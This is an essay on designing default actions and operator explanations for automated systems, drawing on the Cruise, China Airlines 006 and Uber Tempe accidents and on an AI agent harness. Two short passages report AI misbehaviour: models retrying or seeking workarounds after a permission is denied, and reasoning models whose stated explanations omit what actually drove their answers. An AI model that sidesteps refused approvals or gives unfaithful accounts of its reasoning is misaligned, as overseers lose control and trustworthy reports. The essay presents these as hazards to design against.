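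Kröger and Brettin collected almost 30 reasons for such a manoeuvre, including flash ice, software errors, lost radio contact and passengers who misbehave. The reason limits the choice of default. For example, a car that has lost its view to the right should not steer towards the hard shoulder. They also cite a proposal to judge these stops by how often they happen, how risky the car's position is and how quickly someone resolves them. A car that stops once in 1,000 hours and waits 30 minutes for help spends as long in danger as one that stops ten times as often and waits three minutes each time. Existing rules mostly apply only until the car stops, although someone must then decide whether to leave it there or move it.

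### Choosing by expected loss

A designer can compare defaults in five steps:

1. List the states the world may be in at the deadline, including unlikely ones that the sensors can't rule out.
2. Estimate the probability of each state, given what the system has sensed.
3. Write down the loss that each default would cause in each state.
4. Discard any default whose loss in some state exceeds a cap.
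5. From the rest, choose the default with the lowest expected loss, which is the sum of its losses weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose a driverless car has just hit something and stopped. Pulling over to the kerb normally does no harm, but it does 1,000 units of harm if a person is trapped under the car. Staying in the lane always counts as 5 units of harm, because the car blocks traffic and another vehicle might run into it. If the chance that a person is trapped is p, pulling over has an expected harm of 1,000p, so it is better than staying only when p is below 0.5%.

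The relevant p depends on what the car has just sensed. Suppose someone is trapped in one of every 10,000 stops. A designer who used only that figure would always choose to pull over. But suppose the sensors report a bump at the front in 90% of the stops with a trapped person and in 0.5% of the others. After a bump, the chance of a trapped person is

(0.0001 × 0.9) / (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.005) ≈ 1.8%.

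The car should then stay where it is. Without a bump, the chance is about 1 in 100,000, and the car should pull over.

The car could also stay and ask a remote assistant to look, then pull over only if the assistant sees nobody. If the assistant doesn't answer, the car stays. Suppose the short wait adds a loss of 1 and the assistant overlooks a trapped person one time in 20. If someone is trapped, the expected loss is 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 1,001, or about 55.

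| Default | Loss, nobody trapped | Loss, person trapped | Expected loss at p = 0.1% | At p = 1% | At p = 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pull over at once | 0 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 100.0 |
| Stay | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Stay and ask | 1 | 55 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 6.4 |

Asking is best when p is between roughly 0.1% and 7%. Below that range, waiting is hardly worth the trouble, and above it, even a good assistant misses too many people.

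The cap protects against bad estimates of p. Designers can usually judge how much harm a default would do in a given state, but they have little data on how often rare states occur. A cap of 100 on the average loss in any state rules out pulling over at once even at p = 0.1%, and raises the average loss across all states only slightly. A cap on every possible outcome would also rule out asking, because the assistant can make a mistake. Sometimes every default breaks the cap, as when a car stalls on a railway crossing with a person underneath. The designer can then only pick the least bad default or keep the system away from places where this can happen.

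### The Cruise collision

At 9.29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, drove away from a traffic light in San Francisco. A human-driven Nissan was in the lane beside it. A pedestrian had entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against her signal. She crossed the taxi's lane but stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. Both cars kept accelerating. The Nissan hit her at 35 km/h and knocked her into the taxi's lane. The Nissan's driver fled.

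Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the next few seconds from two investigations commissioned by Cruise. The pedestrian entered the taxi's lane 6.6 metres ahead of it. The taxi could have avoided her by braking immediately, but it sent the braking command about half a second later and hit her at 30 km/h.

| Seconds after impact | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | The taxi's software classifies the collision as a side impact |
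| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over the pedestrian |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body resists the movement |
| Within 5 | Remote assistants connect while the taxi is still moving |
| 5.8 | The software registers the wheel slip and begins to slow the taxi |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good |

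The taxi dragged her about six metres at up to 12 km/h. To prevent this, the remote assistants would have had to act in the twentieth of a second between the taxi stopping and moving again.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision, the software chose between two defaults, pulling over or staying put, based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In the crash that prompted the recall, the software wrongly identified a side impact, so it commanded a pullover. According to Koopman, a mapping error also contributed to the movement, and the taxi was already in the kerb lane. The manoeuvre could have continued for 30 metres if the wheel had not slipped.

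The software acted on one description of the crash, although the sensor data supported a much worse one. The taxi had braked because it treated the unidentified object ahead as a possible person. It had tracked the pedestrian until just before the impact, and a side camera showed her legs throughout. With the losses in the example above, a 0.5% chance that she was under the car would have justified staying put.

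The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated how the company dealt with the authorities, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission. The report includes another explanation for the movement, which an engineering director had prepared for a meeting with the federal road safety agency, NHTSA. According to this explanation, the remote staff had labelled the crash a "minor collision", for which the design permitted a pullover. That label can't have caused the movement, since the staff connected after it had begun.

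The next day, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". In meetings with regulators that day, Cruise's staff played or tried to play a video of the whole event, but in most meetings they did not mention the dragging. Connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the video. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Two days later Cruise paused its driverless fleet, and then recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Cruise wrote that with the update, the taxi would have remained stationary. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records the end of the federal investigation, by which time Cruise had ceased operating.

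Cruise estimated that a collision in which this fault posed a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 to 100 million miles. For 1,000 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year, that is between one every two years and five a year. The estimate is too wide to settle the choice of default. If a car pulls over after a collision once every 100,000 miles (an assumed figure), between 0.1% and 1% of these pullovers would be dangerous, and the 0.5% threshold lies inside that range. Better records would hardly have helped, because NHTSA found only five collisions with pedestrians in 2,759 reports. The case for staying put therefore depends mostly on the cap.

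Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote assistance after any detected collision, even if it annoys other road users. He can imagine that Cruise's designers preferred to clear the lane because the city and the press had criticised the company for stranded cars. This is conjecture, but it illustrates a weakness of the method. People complain about blocked lanes every week, so a designer can easily overestimate that loss and give too little weight to an injury that hasn't happened yet.

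### Approval requests that nobody answers

An AI agent that asks for permission and gets no reply also needs a default. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) sets out the options for the harness, the program that carries out the actions a language model requests.

| Policy | Benefit | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time out and deny | The agent doesn't stall | The software answers for the person |
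| Wait without limit | Only the person can answer | The work may stand still |
| Wait and remind once | Only the person can answer, and they hear about the request again | The work may still stand still |

Joshi compared how five harnesses handle unanswered requests, and four of them wait indefinitely. If a user leaves at 6 p.m., the agent asks at 6.10 p.m. whether it may install a program, and the user returns at 8 a.m., the agent waits 13 hours and 50 minutes. If a reminder sent after ten minutes has a 50% chance of reaching the user, who then answers immediately, the average wait falls to 7 hours. If the harness instead denies the request after ten minutes, the agent can work overnight on anything that doesn't need the program, but if everything needs it, the user returns to a failed task instead of a paused one.

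Joshi's rule is that software should never answer a request on behalf of a person who is present. If a schedule or another program started the work, the harness should refuse the request immediately and tell the model that nobody is present. But the user who left at 6 p.m. started the work in person, so the rule would still count them as present. A harness that also checked for recent keyboard activity could treat the rest of the evening as unattended.

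Denying a request when nobody answers is safe only if the situation is safe without the action. Suppose an agent takes a website offline to update it, then asks whether it may restart the server. If the request times out and is denied by default, the site stays down all night. The agent should ask for approval of the whole sequence before it begins. Joshi warns that a message reading only "denied" can lead the model to retry or look for a workaround, and recommends stating who refused and that the action did not take place. After a timeout, the message should say that nobody answered, so that the model doesn't infer an objection.

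Waiting is also risky because the facts can change before an approval arrives. If the agent asks in the evening to delete some unused files and a colleague starts using them overnight, an approval at 8 a.m. could delete files that are now in use. The harness should check again before acting, or ask again. Joshi's catalogue comes largely from building one harness and testing it with scripted model replies. Joshi gives good reasons for these options but doesn't measure how much work each one loses.

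### When a whole fleet takes the same default

The loss from a default can depend on how many systems take it at once. One driverless car that stops in a lane is a nuisance, but hundreds can block each other and the fire brigade, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco power cut. Suppose n stopped cars in one district cause a total loss of 5n + 0.1n², where the second term is the added loss from cars obstructing one another. One car then causes a loss of about 5, while 100 cars cause a loss of 1,500, of which the hundredth car adds about 25.

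Under these assumptions, the hundredth car should pull over unless the chance of a trapped person is above 2.5%, five times the threshold for a lone car. This result is uncomfortable because the trapped person is no safer when the streets are full. The cap on the worst case still rules out an immediate pullover, so the designer has to reduce the number of cars that stop together. A control centre can count the stops in each district and send other cars elsewhere before they stop there too.

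Random delays help when the harm comes from many devices acting at once. If 10,000 electric cars resume charging at 7 kilowatts each when the power returns, the grid suddenly has to supply an extra 70 megawatts. If each charger waits a random time of up to ten minutes, the load grows by about 7 megawatts a minute, and the grid operator has time to respond. Designers can find such problems by identifying single events that would trigger the default everywhere, such as a network outage, a faulty update or a citywide blackout, and then calculating the loss for the whole fleet.

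### Defaults that cannot be undone

After the Cruise taxi stopped, it could have waited ten seconds and still pulled over, but once it had dragged the pedestrian, no later decision could undo the harm. A reversible default causes a loss only until someone corrects it, while an irreversible one causes its full loss immediately. The designer should therefore account for later corrections when estimating losses, and look for a reversible version of each default.

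On the jar line, discarding the jar with a 20% chance of a crack had an expected loss of 0.8. If the arm pushes the jar onto a side tray, the operator can inspect it when she has time. If the extra handling adds a loss of only 0.1, the tray is far better than the bin. But when the tray is full, the line needs another default. The bin is acceptable then, because discarding a jar wastes glass but hurts nobody.

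Stopping is not always reversible either. If the furnace that melts the glass for the jars goes without heat for long enough, the glass hardens inside and can ruin the furnace. A plain stop button is enough for the belt, but the furnace needs a backup heat source that lasts until staff have repaired the main one or drained the glass.

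## Why a system should explain itself rather than act silently

Even when a system automatically takes the right action, it should tell staff, because they may need to do something before that action stops working. Suppose a glass furnace loses its main heat source at midnight and the backup starts by itself. The glass stays liquid, so nobody notices. The backup has fuel for six hours, and the repair takes four. If the system alerts the night shift immediately, they finish the repair with two hours to spare. If they find out only when the backup runs dry at six, the glass hardens while they work.

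The general argument for explaining has four premises:

1. The operator can still affect the outcome, or will soon have to.
2. If the system stays silent, the operator won't know that the situation is abnormal.
3. The message costs less than it saves.
4. The operator can use the message.

If all four premises are true, the system should report what it is doing and why. If any is false, the argument fails for that case, though a message may still be useful for other reasons, such as a later investigation. For instance, if the backup heater also starts every Monday for a planned test, the second premise is false on Mondays because nothing is wrong. Staff would mainly learn to ignore a message sent every Monday.

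### What a silent system hides

The second premise comes mainly from the cognitive scientist Donald Norman. In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) argues that the trouble comes from automation that gives its operators too little feedback, and that people are wrong to blame accidents on too much automation. Such automation can take over a job but cannot handle every abnormality, and it does not comment on its own work as a colleague would.

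One case comes from a 1987 report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Shortly after an airliner levelled off at 35,000 feet, the second officer noticed that the number 3 fuel tank was losing fuel, although he was feeding all the engines from number 2. The captain sent him to look at the wing from the cabin. Meanwhile, the captain saw that the control wheel was tilted and told the first officer to switch off the autopilot. The aircraft began to roll. Fuel was pouring out of one wing, and the autopilot had been keeping the wheel tilted to balance the difference in weight, which by then was about 2,000 pounds.

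The autopilot turns the same wheel that the pilots use, so the evidence had been in front of all three men. Norman accepts this but argues that nothing drew their attention to it. He took part in an informal repeat of the incident in a NASA simulator. The second officer again failed to notice the wheel, even though he had read the report of the original case. One run proves little, but it suggests that a designer shouldn't count an indication as feedback merely because someone could have seen it.

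Norman then asks the reader to imagine the first officer flying by hand in place of the autopilot. In both cases, the captain is not the one flying. But the first officer would probably remark that he was having to correct more and more, and the captain would start looking for the reason. This is a thought experiment, and Norman's own evidence shows that human colleagues can be silent too. In 1979 a commuter plane crashed on its approach to an airport on Cape Cod after the captain had become incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack. The first officer got no reply to his callouts but wasn't alarmed, because this captain hardly ever replied. In an earlier United Airlines simulator study, captains pretended to be incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground.

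Silence can serve as a warning only if the system normally communicates. If a system reports "all normal" every few minutes, its operator can notice when the reports stop, much as a watchdog timer detects a program that has stopped resetting it. The drawback is a stream of messages that contain no new information.

Pilots also lose track of automation that changes its own behaviour. A *mode* is a setting that determines what the automation is trying to achieve, such as holding an altitude or holding the angle of the nose, and some flight-deck systems can switch modes without a command from the pilot. Sarter and Woods (2000), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, a study that used full-mission flight simulation, describe the resulting lack of mode awareness, in which pilots don't know what the automation is doing or will do next. They insist that it is "not simply a pilot problem".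 The two researchers also described the flight-deck automation of that period as strong, silent and difficult to direct. Strength makes the silence more dangerous, because a system with more authority can get further into trouble before anyone notices. (MCAS, the software that pushed down the nose of Boeing's 737 MAX, is the best-known later example.)

Norman argues that designers leave out feedback because the automation works without it. An engineer building a device to keep an aircraft's wings level has finished once the wings stay level, and feedback matters only when the device can no longer keep them there.

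### China Airlines 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 carrying 274 people was flying at 41,000 feet, about 300 nautical miles northwest of San Francisco. The outer engine on the right wing, number 4, failed to speed up with the other three and later went out. The left engines then produced more thrust than the right, which turned and rolled the aircraft to the right. A pilot would normally counter this with the rudder. The autopilot could not move the rudder, so it turned the control wheel left to hold the right wing up. The table is based on the flight recorder data in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986).

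| Time | Event | Control wheel | Bank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10:11:10 | Three engines speed up, number 4 lags | Centred | Level |
| 10:12:42 | Number 4 goes out | 7° left | About 3° left |
| 10:13:10 | The aircraft is losing speed | 20° left | About 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | The autopilot reaches its limit | 22.9° left | About 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | The aircraft is rolling slowly to the right | 22.9° left | Level |
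| 10:14:33 | The aircraft begins to descend | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | The captain disconnects the autopilot | 20° left | 64° right |

For two and a half minutes the autopilot kept the aircraft almost level, until it could correct no further. The captain was watching the falling airspeed and disconnected the autopilot solely to lower the nose faster. The aircraft rolled onto its back and dived into cloud. He regained control at 9,500 feet, after the aircraft had fallen about 31,500 feet and lost parts of its tail. Two people were seriously injured.

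Norman lists this crew among those who were unaware of a developing problem, which is only partly right. They knew the engine had failed, because the flight engineer had seen it on his gauges and told the captain. A message reading "engine 4 has failed" would have added nothing, so the second premise is false for the engine failure. The premise is true for the autopilot, because the crew did not know how much the autopilot was compensating. The NTSB concluded that it "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control.

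Norman also writes that the crew had too little time once the autopilot reached its limit. The NTSB counted from the moment the engine lost thrust and thought they had more than enough. Both can be right, because the useful time came before the limit. If the autopilot had sounded a tone when it had to hold the wheel more than 15° to one side, the tone would have come at about 10:12:59, assuming the wheel moved steadily between 10:12:40 and 10:13:10. That is 44 seconds before the autopilot reached its limit and nearly two minutes before the captain disconnected it.

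The same flight shows how the fourth premise can fail, and why an explanation needs to reach people while they can still believe it. After the aircraft rolled over, its attitude instruments still worked, but the pilots thought they had broken. The first officer had told the captain that the aircraft was banking right, but this didn't help either. By then the captain was disoriented and couldn't use correct information to control the aircraft properly until he came out of the cloud and saw the horizon.

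The NTSB found that the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments, and that his over-reliance on the autopilot contributed. He had been trained to trim the rudder and take the aircraft off autopilot for a while, and if he had done so, he would have felt the growing force in his hands. That criticism of the captain is fair, but it is a poor guide for a designer, who can change the autopilot but can't make every future captain look at the wheel.

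### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Early accounts differed on whether the car had warned the operator. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), settles the question with data from the car.

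| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | Has not detected the pedestrian | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects her; the software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar (a laser sensor) detects an unknown object | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
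| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Finds an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Finds a bicycle fully in its path; "action suppression" begins, with no alert | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Suppression ends; a tone sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
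| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

The car alerted the driver to the emergency only once, with a tone 0.2 seconds before it hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. The tone can't have made her look up, because she had already looked up 0.8 seconds before it sounded. She turned the wheel so soon after the tone that she was probably reacting to what she saw, and she braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

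*Action suppression* was a one-second pause that began whenever the software detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that needed very hard or very sudden braking. During the pause, the software withheld braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, unless the operator took over first. Uber told the investigators that it feared false alarms, which would make the car brake violently for no reason. If a collision still looked unavoidable after the pause, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

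That reasoning may justify the delay in braking, but it does not justify the lack of a warning. A false emergency stop at 45 mph can cause a rear-end crash, whereas a false warning tone makes the operator look at the road, which was already this operator's job. A system can therefore often give a warning even when its confidence is too low for it to act.

However, a tone at the start of the suppression would also have come too late. The police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road. From 43 mph it would have needed about 21 metres to stop, and when suppression began, about 1.2 seconds before impact, it was about 22 metres from the point of impact. To stop short of the pedestrian, the driver or the car had to brake fully at that moment. The table applies the lognormal distribution of driver takeover times assumed earlier to several moments when a tone could have sounded.

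| Moment of the tone | Seconds before impact | Time left to start braking | Drivers who would brake in time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lidar detects an unknown object | 5.2 | 4.0 s | 84% |
| The classification starts to switch | 3.8 | 2.6 s | 57% |
| Volvo's own collision warning, in simulation | 2.5 | 1.3 s | 12% |
| Action suppression begins | 1.2 | 0 s | 0% |

These shares are rough, because an operator absorbed in a phone may be slower than the drivers in the experiments, and a car that had merely slowed might have given the pedestrian time to cross. But whether the first premise holds clearly depends on which moment the designer picks. A person could very probably have prevented the death with 5.2 seconds left, but only the machine could have done so with 1.2 seconds left.

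There is also some evidence that this operator would have acted on an early message. Nineteen minutes before the crash, the system alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. If she had responded as quickly to a tone 5.2 seconds before the impact, she would have taken control with 2.2 seconds left. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road because she was visually distracted by her phone. It also faulted Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little against *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works.

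The Volvo row in the table concerns a system that came with the car. Uber's software switched it off during automated driving because the two sets of radars could interfere and the brakes had no rule for choosing between two commands. In Volvo's simulations, its automatic braking would have started 1.4 seconds before the impact and avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's path. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. Even so, the contrast with the 12% for the warning alone is large, and with so little time left, braking is worth far more than explaining.

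### What a message costs

A tone at 5.2 seconds could sound often, because city streets are full of objects that a car's software can't identify at first. A single message would take perhaps a second of the operator's attention, so the main burden would come from repetition.

Suppose a sensitive trigger catches 95% of real hazards but sounds sixty times an hour, and operators grow so used to it that they respond to only 20% of the tones. They then respond to 19% of real hazards. A stricter trigger catches only half of the hazards but sounds twice an hour, and operators respond to 90% of the tones, so they respond to 45% of real hazards. The stricter trigger protects more people even though it misses more hazards. These numbers are invented, but a designer has to measure the share of hazards detected multiplied by the share of tones that operators respond to, and testing the detector alone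 gives only the first share.

Norman warns against giving every instrument its own threshold and buzzer, which is the obvious way to add feedback. He wanted feedback more like the talk of a good crew, continuous and easy to ignore when nothing is wrong, and admitted that nobody knew how to build it. He thought a program could easily check for one known problem, such as a control wheel that drifts to one side, but that detecting the next, slightly different problem would take a system that understood the aircraft. Today's language models may bring such a system closer, though fluent comments are not evidence that a system has detected the right problem.

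Designers can also reduce needless interruptions by taking account of what the operator is doing. After the crash, Uber installed cameras that sound a chime and send a report to a supervisor when the operator has looked away from the road for several seconds. An operator who keeps watching the road hears no chime. In the last three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. A chime set to three seconds would have sounded seven times, the last time about three seconds before the impact. The last chime would have left little time to avoid the pedestrian, but the six earlier ones and a call from a supervisor might have stopped the operator from looking down.

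Uber's fear of false alarms also turned out to be exaggerated, at least at low speed. The company removed action suppression when it resumed testing and reported no increase in needless hard braking. By then its cars were driving at 25 mph or less, so the result doesn't show what would have happened at 45 mph.

### Experiments with drivers

The accidents show that a system's silence can be disastrous, but not whether a message would have changed the outcome. Two driving-simulator experiments come closer to testing that.

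Koo and colleagues (2015), in *Why did my car just do that?*, studied a car that could brake by itself. They divided 64 participants into four groups. Just before the car braked, one group heard what it was doing ("The car is braking"), one heard the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), one heard both, and one heard nothing. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing drove poorly. Those who heard only the reason drove better and liked the message more. Those who heard both drove most safely but also had more negative feelings.

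The second premise helps to explain this pattern. A driver can feel the car braking, so the first message reveals nothing that silence would have hidden, yet it still takes up attention. The obstacle may be news. The result also warns against choosing messages by asking people which they like, since the safest version was not the most pleasant. (How to word a message and what to put first are matters for the next stage of the design.)

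Du and colleagues (2019), in *Look who's talking now*, tested when an automated car should explain its actions. Each of 32 participants rode in a simulated car under four conditions: no explanation, an explanation before the car acted, an explanation afterwards, and an explanation followed by a chance to approve or reject the action. Participants trusted the car more and preferred it when it explained itself before acting. The researchers found no difference in anxiety or mental workload.

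This is weaker support for explaining first than it may appear. Trust and preference can help sell cars, but neither measures whether drivers made better decisions, and a driver can trust a car too much. The participants also didn't have to take over within a few seconds. Finding no difference in workload mildly supports the third premise, although 32 people are too few to rule out a modest effect. Together, the two experiments suggest that a short reason given in advance can help drivers, but they don't show how much it helps someone who has looked away for ten minutes and has five seconds to respond.

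### Time, trust and accuracy

Hearing an explanation takes up part of the time it is meant to save. At a normal speaking rate of about two and a half words a second, "Obstacle ahead" takes 0.8 seconds and "The car is braking because of an obstacle ahead" takes 3.6. In Tempe, the longer message would have taken most of the four seconds left after the lidar detected something. The system can sound a tone before giving the reason, so that the operator is already looking up while listening.

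A language model also takes time to write an explanation. At the speeds Barazandeh and colleagues measured on their server, a 40-token explanation would take 1.1 seconds under light load and 2.4 seconds under heavy load, not counting the wait for the first token. Where seconds matter, designers should write the messages beforehand and let the system choose among them.

The objection that explanations create misplaced trust is harder to answer. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. But Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments, many of them involving mazes, with 731 people and found that explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the answer much easier than working it out. A route drawn through a maze is easier to check than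 a paragraph of plausible reasons. An explanation that would be harmless when there is time to check it could mislead someone with ten seconds to decide.

A system under time pressure should mostly report facts that the operator can verify at a glance. "Holding the wheel 20° left" gives a pilot something to check, while "Engine failure under control" may encourage him to stop checking.

Explanations also tend to be wrong when the system is wrong. If the car in Tempe had explained its view of the road 2.5 seconds before the impact, it would have reported a bicycle travelling in the next lane, out of its way. An operator who believed this would have had a reason to keep looking at her phone. The software treated each new classification as a new object and discarded the old one's past positions, so it never detected that something was steadily crossing the road. The most useful true message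 would have been that the software had changed its classification of an object ahead several times.

A language model's explanation of what it did may not match the actual cause. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to test questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. These were early 2025 models answering exam questions, so the percentages may not apply to a current agent. But an operator is safer relying on a log of the agent's actions, recorded by separate software, than on the agent's own explanation of why it acted.

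Giving some warnings but not others creates a subtler danger. Norman later applied his argument to automated cars and predicted that people supervising a car that almost always drives well will become complacent. Warnings can make this worse if the operator starts to rely on them. The Uber car sounded alerts when it was about to leave its mapped area or when a sensor failed. An operator who had learned this could reasonably, but wrongly, take silence to mean that the road was clear. Designers therefore have to tell operators which problems the system will not report. When a job depends on constant watching, they should also be reluctant to add a warning that works only most of the time.

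### Before, during or after the action

The system should explain before acting if the operator's answer could change the action and there is enough time to deliver the message and get the answer. It should also explain when no action is due yet but the operator may soon have to take over. For example, the autopilot on China Airlines 006 could have given its warning at 15° while still flying the aircraft, at no risk to anyone.

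A system should act and explain at the same time when the action can't wait but the operator has something to do next. A car that brakes hard for a pedestrian should sound its tone as it brakes, because the driver may have to steer, or hold the brake when the software lets go. The furnace's backup heater should start at once and send its message in the same second. Neither system needs permission to act, but acting silently would waste time the operator could use.

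If the operator can't affect an action and a message would only distract, the system should explain the action afterwards. On the inspection line that Shin and colleagues simulated, each part reaches the diverter 400 milliseconds after it passes the camera, so a message about a single part couldn't help anyone. A summary every few minutes could still show that the machine has started to reject half the parts.

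An explanation given after a system acts must still reach the operator before their next decision. Cruise's remote assistants connected while the taxi was still moving, and they needed to know immediately that it had hit someone and lost track of her.

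## What to tell the person

An automated ferry is crossing a harbour at 5 metres per second while its master supervises from the wheelhouse. At dusk its camera picks up a dark shape in the water 190 metres ahead, either a kayak or a piece of driftwood. The software could steer round it but can't choose a side because it can't determine whether the shape is moving. The master has 30 seconds to choose a better action before the ferry is 40 metres from the shape and stops by default. Stopping protects anyone in the water, but standing passengers may fall, and the ferry will block the channel.

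### Five pieces of information

A message about a late decision should contain five things, in this order:

| Content | On the ferry | What the master lacks if the message ends before this |
| --- | --- | --- |
| That the system has not decided | "Object ahead, no decision." | He may assume that the software is dealing with it |
| The default action and its time | "Stopping in thirty seconds." | He doesn't know how long he has, or whether he can safely do nothing |
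| What he can do | "Steer, or press left or right." | He has to search for the right control |
| What is known and unknown | "Kayak or driftwood, movement unknown." | He has to work this out by looking |
| What the system has tried | "Searchlight didn't help." | He may repeat a failed attempt |

Leaving out a line does less harm the further down the table it appears. The master may not respond at all without the first line, but he wastes only a few seconds without the last.

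At two and a half words a second, the message takes 8.8 seconds to speak. If a radio call drowns it out after four seconds, the master already knows that the ferry will stop by itself. In reverse order, he would hear only "Searchlight didn't help. Kayak or driftwood, movement unknown. Steer, or" in those four seconds, and he wouldn't know the deadline.

Putting the default before the master's options is the most debatable choice. An aircraft's collision-avoidance system begins with the action, such as "climb", but it has already chosen the manoeuvre. If the ferry's message began with "steer", the master might turn the wheel before learning that he could safely leave it alone. The action should come first when the default is dangerous and only one response will help, for example if the engines have failed and the ferry will drift into the shape unless someone drops the anchor.

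### When a problem is beyond the system

Published requirements rarely cover the first line of this message. One exception is NASA's human-system standard, which requires a decision aid to notify the operator "when a problem or situation is beyond the aid's capability". Mavridou and colleagues found only three such requirements among the 361 they collected, compared with 49 on supporting decisions in general. The count depends on which documents they chose, but it suggests that standards writers think more about the advice a system gives than about the times when it has none.

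The US Federal Aviation Administration requires an automated system to indicate whether it or the person is expected to perform an operation at a given time. Under a second requirement, early warnings of a failure should allow for the time the user needs to adjust to the extra work, so the designer has to know that time before writing the message.

The operator also needs to know why the system is stuck, because the reason determines what would help. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks whether European rules allow police forces to share personal data. The software can fail to reach a decision for two reasons. If no rule applies because the description of the case is incomplete, it prompts the user for the missing fact most likely to settle the matter. If several rules apply and contradict each other, it records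 the conflict for an expert who can repair the rules.

In 30 seconds, the ferry's master can supply a missing fact, but he can't rewrite the rules. If two limits conflict, the system should tell him which two so that he can choose between them. If a fact is missing, the system should ask for one he can find in time. Suppose answering "Is it moving?" would settle 70% of such cases but takes 40 seconds of watching, while answering "Can you see a person?" would settle 40% and takes five seconds. With 30 seconds left, only the second question is worth asking. The police software doesn't need this calculation because its users have no comparable deadline.

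### A model of what operators need to know

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed a general model of such information for the US Army Research Laboratory. They adapted it from Endsley's account of situation awareness, which runs from perceiving things to understanding them to predicting what comes next. Their model has three levels:

1. The system's current state, goals and proposed action ("passing left").
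2. Its reasons and the constraints it considered ("the shape is drifting right").
3. Its predictions, with their uncertainty ("will probably clear it by 20 metres").

In Endsley's account, each level builds on the one before, but an operator can use these levels separately. Chen and colleagues suggest that the proposed action and the predicted outcome may be enough when time is short. They don't expect more transparency to always raise trust, since an operator who learns that a system is unreliable should trust it less.

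The model fits a system that has a plan better than it fits one that has failed to make a plan. On the ferry, the default takes the place of the proposed action, and the prediction is that the ferry will stop, and when. But all three levels describe the system, and none covers what the operator can do. A designer who followed the model exactly could fully explain the ferry's difficulty and still leave out the buttons the operator can press.

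*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews experiments from three research programmes that used the model. In the first, participants watched a simulated landscape for threats while keeping track of a robot that carried supplies. They understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its behaviour better when its display covered all three levels than when it omitted the predictions. Also showing how uncertain the robot was about its information did not help further.

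The second programme tested how much reasoning to give. Participants guided a convoy with help from RoboLeader, software that recommended changes of route. One group saw only the recommendation, another also saw a reason such as "Dense fog ahead", and a third saw the reason and the age of the information, as in "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour". When participants knew little about the alternative route, the short reason improved their choices and made them less likely to accept bad advice. Adding the age removed the benefit, perhaps because people weren't sure what "1 hour" meant. Participants also reported more trust in the two versions that led to worse choices. In a second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and the reasons no longer gave a clear benefit.

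In the third programme, students chose between plans that software had drawn up for several uncrewed vehicles. Mercado and colleagues (2016) found that participants were best at accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones when they saw all three levels, and that they took no longer to decide. Stowers and colleagues repeated the study with a slightly different display and found that people again made the best decisions with the fullest information, but took longer to make them.

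That extra time may be harmless when someone is choosing a patrol plan, but on the ferry it uses up part of the 30 seconds. None of these programmes tested a system that had run out of time without a plan, so they are better evidence for adding a short, unambiguous reason and a prediction than for any particular emergency message.

### Stating how likely the danger is

Unlike an ordinary on-off alarm, a graded alarm uses different signals for different ranges of probability, so the operator can tell an unlikely problem from a nearly certain one.

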